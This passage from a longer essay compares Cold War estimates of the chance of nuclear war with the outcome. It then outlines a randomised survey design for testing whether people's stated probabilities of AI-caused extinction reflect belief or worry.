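During the Cold War, politicians, scientists and ordinary people gave numerical estimates of the chance of nuclear war, and most of the periods they covered ended long ago without one. Comparing the estimates with that outcome tests their accuracy in a way that asking people about their worry cannot, though the test is weak for all but the highest estimates. Several of the best-known estimates need tracing to their original wording first, because their meaning changed as people repeated them.

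### Snow's certainty

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, argued that nations had a choice. They could accept limits on nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, and run some risk. Without an agreement, the arms race would speed up, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off". Snow is often remembered as having predicted, without conditions, that a nuclear bomb was certain to go off within ten years.

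Snow's forecast failed. A defender could say that his conditions never came about, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban all tests except underground ones, but the rest of his second course did happen. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the world's arsenals grew until 1986, when they held about 70,000 warheads. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

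Snow called it a "statistical truth" that if enough states made enough weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. This may be true over a long enough time, but we can't infer a date from it. If each of 10,000 weapons had a one in a million chance of exploding in any year, the chance of at least one explosion in ten years would be about 10%. For that to reach 95%, each weapon's yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 33,000, and Snow offered no evidence that it was so high.

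The word "certainty" also helped his case. Between a risk and a certainty, he said, a sane man does not hesitate. If he had put the chance of disaster at 60%, his listeners would have had to weigh one risk against another. He insisted that he was speaking as responsibly as he could, so he probably believed what he said, but a person might also claim certainty for its effect.

### Five estimates of one crisis

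In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Americans close to the decisions later gave very different figures for the danger:

| Who | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, president | between one in three and even | war with the Soviet Union |
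| Paul Nitze, assistant secretary of defense | one in ten | nuclear war |
| Robert McNamara, secretary of defense | one in 50 | nuclear war |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | one in 100 | nuclear war |
| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | about zero | nuclear war |

Kennedy's figure comes from a 1965 biography by his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who wrote that the president later gave it as the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war. Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* still attributes the figure to Kennedy, as the chance of "escalation to war". A 2007 Harvard Gazette article credits the same range to historians judging in hindsight, and adds that 100 million people would have died. It thus presents one man's recollection as a scholarly finding and describes a nuclear war, although the war in Sorensen's account might have stayed conventional.

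Kennedy's odds were about 33 to 50 times Bundy's, though both men sat in the same meetings. Part of the gap may arise because Kennedy was estimating the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear war. Both could be right only if no more than 2% or 3% of such wars would have gone nuclear, which is hard to believe of two nuclear powers fighting over nuclear missiles. If one in five would have, Kennedy's figure implies a 7% to 10% chance of nuclear war, which is still at least seven times Bundy's.

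Kennedy also gave his odds within about a year of the crisis, while Bundy's seem to date from decades later. People who know how something ended tend to remember it as more predictable than it was, which would lower a late estimate. A president might also want people to think he had steered the country through great danger. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, warns that participants had reasons to play down the risk at some times and exaggerate it at others.

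Bundy's conduct suggests that he believed his low estimate of one in 100 for the 1962 crisis. According to the National Security Archive, he and McNamara spoke out in the early 1980s because President Reagan's apparent taste for brinkmanship alarmed them, and they told the public that American nuclear superiority had not resolved the crisis. Since Bundy was trying to alarm people about nuclear war, he had good reason to give a higher number. His estimate also fits his general view, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, that the chance of nuclear war had shrunk with every decade since 1945. He was still worried, and wrote that in such a matter a very small risk can be much too large for comfort.

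McNamara is an even clearer example of someone whose stated probability did not match his worry. In a 1986 book he recalled fearing that he might never see another Saturday night. A year later, at a Harvard meeting of Kennedy's surviving advisers, he put the chance of nuclear war at one in 50, implying a 98% chance that he would see that Saturday. If he had based his estimate on his evidently strong fear, one in 50 would be a strangely low number.

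### Figures that match policies

Nye, who attended the Harvard meeting, noticed that each man's estimate of the risk matched the policy he had favoured (*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, 2012). Dillon, who could not see how the crisis could have led to nuclear war, had been willing to push the Soviets harder than McNamara had. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also thought the risk low, and complained that the United States should have removed Fidel Castro. McNamara had become more cautious as the crisis went on.

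Nye assumes the advisers' beliefs caused the policies they favored, as they should have if the figures were their actual degrees of belief. But the advisers gave these figures 25 years later, when each had a record to defend. Someone who had pressed for an invasion could hardly tell a room of historians that he had thought it would probably start a nuclear war. A sincere belief and a later justification would both produce a figure that matches the policy, so the match isn't evidence for one over the other.

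Kennedy's conduct is mixed evidence of how likely he thought war was. According to an account in The New York Review of Books, he was so afraid that some colonel might start a war that he ordered nuclear missiles defused, so that any order to fire would have to come from the White House. When a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, he held back from the retaliation that he and his advisers had agreed on. Both actions suggest that he thought war was close. Yet he had begun the blockade, and a one in three chance of a war that killed 100 million people is an expected loss of 33 million lives. He may have thought that leaving the missiles in place was almost as dangerous, he may not have meant nuclear war, or the odds may have described how the week had felt. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, likewise explains the crisis partly by the decision makers' varying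 fear.

### What the public expected

From the 1940s on, Gallup and other pollsters asked Americans whether they expected another world war. Tom Smith's 1988 review *Nuclear Anxiety* gathered many of these questions. The share who expected war rose after events such as North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in late 1979, and fell in calmer years.

People who think war is more likely after an invasion may just be learning from the news, but the size of the change and the time span in the question matter. Suppose someone puts the chance of war at 2% a year, or 18% over ten years. A crisis then leads her to raise the chance for the coming year to 12%, while her estimates for later years stay the same. Her one-year figure has risen sixfold, but her ten-year figure should rise only to 27%. If people's ten-year answers swing as widely as their one-year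 answers, they are probably reporting how dangerous the present feels, unless they think each crisis has changed the risk for the whole decade. Polls that record only the share of people who call war likely can't distinguish between these explanations, because a small change in belief can move many people from calling war unlikely to calling it likely.

In 1984 Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported that 38% of Americans, and half of those under 30, thought all-out nuclear war likely within ten years. In a Gallup poll at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans gave a world war at least even odds within ten years, though some of those who answered 50 may have meant that they didn't know.

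Most of the time, however, few people named nuclear war when pollsters asked an open question about the country's most important problem. Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick examined this pattern in 1986, distinguishing the threat people perceive from its salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind when a question offers no list. A person can put the chance of nuclear war at 30% and still answer "inflation", just as an AI researcher who takes extinction seriously can name misinformation as her one worry.

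In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research on ordinary people's reactions to nuclear war. The typical person she described thought nuclear war not very probable, did not expect to survive one, seldom worried about it, and favoured a freeze on both sides' weapons but did nothing to bring one about. Robert Jay Lifton might have called this psychic numbing, but people who think a disaster improbable have little reason to worry about it every day, and inaction is weak evidence of what anyone expects. The minority who said they expected war are harder to explain, though evidence that they saved less suggests that at least some of them really did expect it.

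### Later experts

In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in national security. He asked them for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world, which could mean a single bomb set off by terrorists. Their average answer was 16.4% for the next five years and 29.2% for the next ten. As the same people answered for both periods, the horizon index applies. It is

ln(1 − 0.292) / ln(1 − 0.164) ≈ 1.93

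and a constant yearly risk gives 2. Averages can hide inconsistent individuals, but as a group these specialists responded to the length of the period almost exactly as a forecaster should. They did much better than the ordinary forecasters did on the Assad question.

The Lugar survey's estimate has also been distorted in repetition. A page by the Federation of American Scientists puts it "in the 10% per year range", but 29.2% in ten years is about 3.4% a year. A figure near 10% a year fits the survey's combined estimate of up to 70% in ten years for any nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack. The same page quotes Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, as saying that the use of nuclear weapons in some ten-year period was "very possible", and converts this to about 10% a year, which would be a 65% chance over ten years. Kissinger gave no number and might have meant 65%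 or 20%.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, more recently estimated that the risk of a full-scale nuclear war was around 1% a year, give or take a factor of three, from the end of the Cold War until Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He argues that 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the chance of getting through sixty years without a war would have been less than one in 500. A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low to him because it would mean expecting present policies to prevent such a war for about a thousand years. If a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis happened every sixty years, the world would have to survive ten to twenty of them in that time.

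Hellman's result depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. He puts the chance that a crisis of that kind ends in full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%. One such crisis every sixty years, at exactly 10%, adds only 0.17% a year, which is closer to the figure he rejects than to the 1% he accepts. To reach 1%, he needs a higher chance per crisis or a good deal of risk from lesser incidents. At the same frequency, Kennedy's odds would give 0.6% to 0.8% a year if they referred to nuclear war, while Bundy's would give less than 0.02%.

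*Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) adds that Hellman has informally polled about 1,000 people over ten years, and that the vast majority agreed that 10% a year seems too high and 0.1% too low. This is weak support, because the two numbers may have anchored the answers. If Hellman had asked about 0.1% and 0.001%, many of them might have settled on 0.01%.

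### What quiet decades can show

If the risk of nuclear war is a constant h per year, the chance of forty years without one is (1 − h)^40. The last column below divides that chance at a risk of 0.1% a year by the chance at the risk shown, which gives the factor by which forty years without nuclear war favour 0.1% over the risk shown.

| Yearly chance of war | Chance of forty quiet years | Factor in favour of 0.1% |
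|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 65 |
| 6.7% (50% in ten years) | 6% | 15 |
| 2% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 67% | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 1 |

Forty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a 10% yearly risk but hardly any evidence against 1%. Even a 2% yearly risk, which would make nuclear war more likely than not within 35 years, leaves an almost 50% chance of avoiding it for 40. Somebody who thought 2% and 0.1% equally plausible in 1950 should have thought 0.1% about twice as plausible by 1990. Over the 66 years that Hellman counts from 1955, the factor rises only to about 3.6.

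The peaceful outcome of the Cuban missile crisis is only weak evidence against Kennedy's estimate. He put the chance of war between one in three and even, which made peace 50% to 67% likely, while Bundy's figure made it 99% likely. The outcome therefore favours Bundy by a factor of two at most, although their odds of war differed by a factor of at least fifty. The specialists Lugar surveyed put the chance of a decade without a nuclear attack at 71%, and no attack occurred.

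The lack of a nuclear war by 1993 counts against the Americans who in 1983 put its chance at 50% or more, but less than their number suggests. If a thousand people each gave a 50% chance, they were all forecasting the same event, and an event with a 50% chance fails to occur half the time. Their answers become suspect only if people kept giving them, because if the chance of war were 50% each decade, four decades in a row would pass without one only one time in sixteen.

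The arithmetic above also assumes that someone would be alive to count the years whether or not there was a nuclear war. If a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to know that peace had failed, and some philosophers conclude that surviving gives us no evidence of how great the danger was. A full-scale war would probably have left some survivors, so this objection weakens the evidence from decades without nuclear war but doesn't eliminate it.

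### Dread or luck

Dread may have inflated the Cold War estimates. Snow's certainty is the best example, and some of the public's fifty-fifty answers may be another. Alternatively, the higher estimates may have been reasonable and the world lucky. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that how close the world came to a nuclear holocaust "remains a topic of dispute", and that some scholars think only a good deal of luck prevented one.

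The argument that luck prevented nuclear war relies on near-accidents, which a count of years without war leaves out. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss has come up tails, but a coin that wobbles on its edge before falling is more worrying than one that drops flat. His example is Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the fuel caught fire. Its tyres had already failed at least ten times as often as those of slower aircraft, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank, so anyone who had studied the tyres could have seen that the perfect record was misleading.

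Kennedy and his advisers did not know about several of the dangers in the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers used practice depth charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface, unaware that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. According to a member of one crew, whose account came out forty years later, the captain ordered his torpedo armed before he was talked out of using it. On the same day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles that their pilots could have fired on their own. Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons and permission to use them against an invasion.

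Daniel Ellsberg had worked on American nuclear war plans. In a passage from his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine*, which appears in Milan's *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he puts the chance of all-out war on the worst day at far more than one in 100, and above Nitze's one in ten, for reasons that he says no American knew for thirty or forty years. Bundy's estimate may therefore have been reasonable given what he knew in 1962 and still far too low. Kennedy lacked the same information, so if his figure was closer to the truth, it may have been because he allowed for problems he couldn't foresee, or because he was frightened and happened to be right.

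Estimating the risk of war from near-accidents still requires someone to judge how close each one came. Hellman thinks a chance of about 25% that the submarine would have used its torpedo is not unreasonable, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. A calmer reader could say the incident shows why it is sensible to require more than one officer's agreement. If the Cold War had four serious near-accidents in forty years, and each had a one in five chance of leading to nuclear war, the yearly risk was 2%. If each had a one in 100 chance, it was 0.1%. Both figures are consistent with four near-accidents and no war, and a reader's dread or confidence can influence the choice between them, as it can influence a forecast.

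The fear behind high estimates of nuclear war may also have made war less likely. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Bundy was sure fear of nuclear war had kept Eisenhower and Kennedy from being adventurous, despite America's overwhelming nuclear superiority. If so, Kennedy's high odds could have been right when the crisis began and wrong by the end because he acted on them. The calmer advisers wanted a harder line, and Dillon's estimate of "about zero" looks accurate partly because Kennedy did not act on it. McNamara later said that an air strike and invasion would almost surely have drawn a nuclear attack, and that the United States would have had to respond with nuclear weapons.

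## Combining the tests in one survey

Forty years without a nuclear war could not show whether Kennedy or Bundy had judged the risk in the Cuban crisis better, and waiting won't settle much about extinction from AI either. Researchers who want to know what a P(doom) measures have to question the people who state it, and a single test will miss some people whose worry affects their figures. Carla can pass a consistency check, but she may lower her figures when given another way to say that she is frightened. Ben passes both tests, and only a test that changes his mood would show that worry had raised his figure.

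Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, combined several tests across four surveys, with 13,897 completed questionnaires, to check whether Americans who said that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election believed it. Asking people to ignore their personal feelings made no detectable difference, and neither did letting them say first that electing Joe Biden was the wrong decision. Money made a small difference. In November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Donald Trump would be president the day after the inauguration, but only 20.9% chose a lottery ticket that paid out if he was. About a fifth of those who made the prediction apparently did not believe it. The people who said fraud had decided the election split about evenly between confident believers and uncertain guessers, so a survey about AI should also ask people how sure they are.

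### The questions, in order

The survey needs two sessions, about two weeks apart. In the first, researchers would:

1. tell people that they will be able to say how likely some events are, how worried they are about them, and anything else they wish to add;
2. ask for the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036, with half the sample answering as a percentage (decimals allowed) and half as "1 in X";
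3. ask for the same chance by the end of 2126, then the chance that AI kills at least a million people by each date, and the chance that AI far more capable than people exists by each date;
4. ask how worried people are about each of these disasters, once on a scale from 0 to 10 and once in words;
5. ask for a harmless, unrelated forecast, such as the chance that the next world chess champion will be left-handed;
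6. repeat question 2 in the other format;
7. give a short quiz on the arguments for and against expecting a catastrophe.

In the second session they would:

8. show a random half of the sample a frightening film clip that has nothing to do with AI, and the other half a dull one;
9. repeat question 2 in the format each person saw first, and then the chess question;
10. repeat the worry questions, then ask what people think the study is about and invite comments.

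The announcement in step 1 comes from the work of David Gal and Derek Rucker, who first demonstrated response substitution. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes their experiments. In one, people read about Anne, a hostess who bought a $250 fondue set and never used it again, and rated her as less intelligent if they had not yet had a chance to call her wasteful. In another, people imagined an excellent meal at a redecorated restaurant and rated the décor. Those who thought their rating might convey their view of the whole restaurant rated the décor lower, and presumably more honestly, when they knew they could comment later. Researchers can leave the announcement out for a random half of the sample and use the difference between the halves to estimate how many Carlas there are. Gal also wondered whether people might start to believe what they say. If so, a Carla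 who keeps saying 10% may become a Ben.

The instructions should also explain the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely as not, and that 0% means it will certainly never occur. This may discourage people from writing 50 for "don't know". Respondents should all give exact figures and make the same assumptions about regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that its audience gave much higher figures than AI researchers had, and lists answer bands and added wording about companies going ahead "unimpeded" among the possible reasons.

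People adjust later answers to fit earlier ones, so only first answers give a clean comparison of the two formats or the two dates. These comparisons work best between different people, and half the sample should see the questions for 2126 first. Other comparisons, such as whether a person's figure moved after the clip, require asking the same person twice.

The quiz comes last in the first session because its questions would teach people arguments they had not heard. Job titles are a poor substitute for the quiz, since many of the machine learning specialists in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* did not know the core ideas of AI safety. The clip comes immediately before the probability question because a mild mood soon fades.

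### A clip that says nothing about AI

A film about rogue machines would frighten people, but it might also give them reasons to expect a catastrophe. The obvious alternative is a ghost story, which could frighten them without giving them such reasons.

*Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* used a four-minute trailer for a horror film about a ghost called Sadako. In a pilot study, viewers' fear scores rose from 7.0 to 12.7, and no other negative emotion changed significantly. Raising fear without significantly changing anger matters because the two emotions pushed risk estimates in opposite directions in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*.

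A survey could also raise worry itself. In the experiments in *Intolerance of Uncertainty*, people thought about something bad that might happen to them while following instructions designed to make the uncertainty harder to bear. They reported more worry than a control group. Researchers using this task would have to exclude misfortunes involving AI.

Tasks about the hazard are unsuitable, even when they change people's feelings as intended. Small, Lerner and Fischhoff (2006), in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, had Americans write about what made them most angry or most sad about the attacks of 11 September. In the angry group, 73% mentioned a cause of the attacks, compared with 33% in the sad group, so the task changed what people thought about as well as how they felt. *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* reports that people who imagined the consequences of risky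 situations felt worse and saw more risk than people who did arithmetic. But imagining a disaster can also bring to mind ways it could happen.

### A model of the answers

Researchers can then use the survey to estimate how much worry adds to an answer:

logit(stated) = logit(credence) + λ × (worry − reference worry) + format effect + error

The logit of a probability p is its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 for 50%, −2.2 for 10% and −4.6 for 1%. Adding to a logit multiplies the odds, so no adjustment can push a probability below 0% or above 100%. Worry is measured from 0 to 10, and λ (lambda) is the change in log odds that one more point of worry produces. The reference is the level of worry researchers choose for comparing people. "Credence" here means what a person would believe at that level, so Ben's is 3% even though he sincerely believes 10%.

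The format effect is the average difference between the two answer formats, and it could be much larger than the effect of worry. The Forecasting Research Institute's median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a drop of 13.6 in log odds. Answers of exactly zero have log odds of minus infinity. Grilo left them out of his averages, but a survey can ask the people who gave them a follow-up question.

Take an invented case. A woman states 10%, her worry is 8, the reference is 3 and λ is 0.25. Ignoring format and error:

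- the logit of 10% is ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20
- worry has added 0.25 × (8 − 3) = 1.25
- her logit at the reference level is −2.20 − 1.25 = −3.45
- the odds are e^−3.45 = 0.032, a probability of about 3.1%

The result depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|
| −0.1 (worry lowers estimates) | 15% |
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% |
| 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |

The model also adjusts low figures. If a man states 0.5% and his worry is 0, a λ of 0.25 raises his figure to about 1.1%.

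### Why λ needs a randomised task

The survey needs the clip, although skipping it would be cheaper. Calculating λ from how strongly worry and stated probability are associated in the first session would treat Anna's worry, which follows from her belief, as if it had caused the belief.

Suppose worry has no effect on anybody's answer, so the true λ is 0. People's log odds have a standard deviation of 2. Each extra point of log odds makes a person half a point more worried, and temperament and other influences add variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. The slope of log odds on worry is their covariance divided by the variance of worry:

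(0.5 × 4) / (0.25 × 4 + 4) = 0.4

A researcher who treated this slope as λ would cut Anna's 10% to 1.5%, although worry had not raised it. Controlling for quiz scores would not fix this, because people with the same knowledge can still reach different beliefs and worry accordingly.

The clip avoids this because chance decides who sees it. The two groups start with the same beliefs on average, and a ghost gives neither group any evidence about AI. Therefore

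λ = difference in average logit between the groups / difference in average worry

If the frightened group's logit is 0.25 higher and its worry is one point higher, λ is 0.25. Stating a higher probability could make people report more worry, so researchers should measure the clip's effect on worry in a separate pilot group that never sees the probability question.

This λ will leave out much of what Carla does, because she writes 10 out of a wish for somebody to act, and a ghost story gives her no new reason to want that. The announcement in step 1 is the right test for her.

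### How large λ might be, and how many people it takes

Nobody has measured λ for extinction, but it can be roughly estimated from experiments on other risks. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 results on whether fear makes people avoid risks or judge them to be greater. In experiments that induced fear, the average correlation was 0.15, which means a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between frightened and other people. Joseph, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *The manipulation of affect*, found that mood tasks change feelings by 1.32 standard deviations on average. If a standard deviation is 2.5 points for worry and 2 for log odds, λ is about 0.6 / 3.3, or 0.18. The extinction forecasts that Grilo analysed have about twice that standard deviation in log odds, which would raise λ to 0.36. An invented value of 0.25 is therefore not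 absurd. But the results that Wake and colleagues combined varied widely, and many came from gambling tasks.

A horror trailer will probably change worry about AI much less than it changes fear. Suppose it adds one point of worry, λ is 0.25, and people's answers in the two sessions correlate at 0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 500 people per group if the standard deviation of log odds is 2, and about 2,000 if it is 4. They would have to recruit more people than that, since only 82% of Graham and Yair's respondents returned for a second survey.

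Even then, λ would be uncertain by about 0.18 either way, so the adjusted figure for the woman who stated 10% could be anywhere from 1.3% to 7%.

### Reading the results

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The clip raises worry but not stated probabilities | The figures behave like credences, at least when the fear is brief |
| The clip raises the AI figure but not the chess figure | Worry raises estimates, as it did Ben's |
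| The clip raises both figures | Mood changes how people use percentages in general |
| The clip lowers the AI figure | Defensive minimization, as with Dennis |
| The announcement lowers figures, mostly among worried people | Response substitution, as with Carla |
| "1 in X" answers are far lower but rank people in the same order | The figures can compare people but cannot be taken literally |
| Worried people give higher figures | Fits both belief and worry, since either can cause the other |
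| A person gives the same figure for 2036 and 2126 | Fits both, unless she expects far more capable AI to arrive late |
| People with high quiz scores give higher figures | Fits both: the arguments persuaded them, or worry led them to the arguments |
| The clip changes neither worry nor probabilities | Fits both, because the clip did not work |

Since people like Ben and people like Dennis can cancel each other out, researchers should estimate λ separately for those who gave high figures in the first session and those who gave low ones.

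### Where the design fails

The fear caused by a four-minute clip is a poor substitute for years of dread. The clip may raise worry from 4 to 5, but the adjustment assumes that each point between 3 and 8 has the same effect. The people with the most dread may also respond least. An earlier Canadian version of the uncertainty task worked only on people who were not already anxious.

Some respondents will guess the purpose when a horror trailer is followed by a question about human extinction. They may raise their estimate to be helpful or keep it low to show that the trailer didn't affect them. Presenting the trailer as a separate study helps a little. Researchers can't just discard the respondents who guess correctly, because the horror group will contain more of them and the two groups would no longer be comparable. They should report results with and without these respondents.

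High estimates are rare in many samples. If one person in forty gives 50% or more, a sample of 4,000 includes only 100 such people, and a λ calculated from those 100 would be uncertain by about 1.1 either way. Researchers would have to use a λ for this group that comes mostly from people who said 1% or 5%.

Finally, no experiment can determine which level of worry to use as the reference. In the invented case, a reference of 0 gives 1.5%, a reference of 5 gives 5%, and a reference of 8 leaves the 10% unchanged. Zero may not be neutral, because someone who feels no concern may not bother to think about the evidence. The sample's average worry is no better if the whole sample is frightened. Publishing the adjusted figure for several reference levels is more honest than choosing one.

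### Questions for a single speaker

A listener with one person's figure has no λ for that person and shouldn't borrow one from a survey. Asking questions is more useful, and guides to expert judgment suggest what to watch for. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, warn that context can bias experts' judgments, and a television interview is quite a context. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022) lists confusing values with facts among the serious problems with the usual ways of consulting experts. "How bad would it be?" and "How likely is it?" therefore need separate answers. The listener could say at the start that she will ask about both, and then ask:

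1. Which event do you mean, by what date, and assuming what about regulation?
2. What are the lowest and highest figures you would find plausible, and what is your best guess?
3. What would you say for the next hundred years, and for AI killing a million people?
4. What could happen in the next two years that would halve your figure, or double it?
5. How worried are you, from 0 to 10?
6. Would you give the same figure if nobody else were going to hear it?

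Someone who cannot answer the first question is probably not making a forecast, and a wide range in answer to the second may be enough to explain a high figure. The last question is meant for Carla, but it is also fair to ask Hinton, because he has said that the point of giving numbers is to show that the risk is serious. It is equally fair to ask Huang what would double his "virtually no chance".

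These questions won't separate Anna from Ben, because both believe their figures and can defend them. The listener can instead ask what last changed the figure. If it was an argument the speaker can repeat, the listener can judge it for herself, whatever the speaker felt on hearing it.

Speakers can make these tests unnecessary by reporting their probability and their worry separately. For example, a speaker could say, "I think there is about a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2036, and anything from 0.5% to 10% seems plausible to me. My worry is 8 out of 10, because of what we would lose." The same format works for someone who is calm about a 20% chance or terrified of a 0.1% chance.
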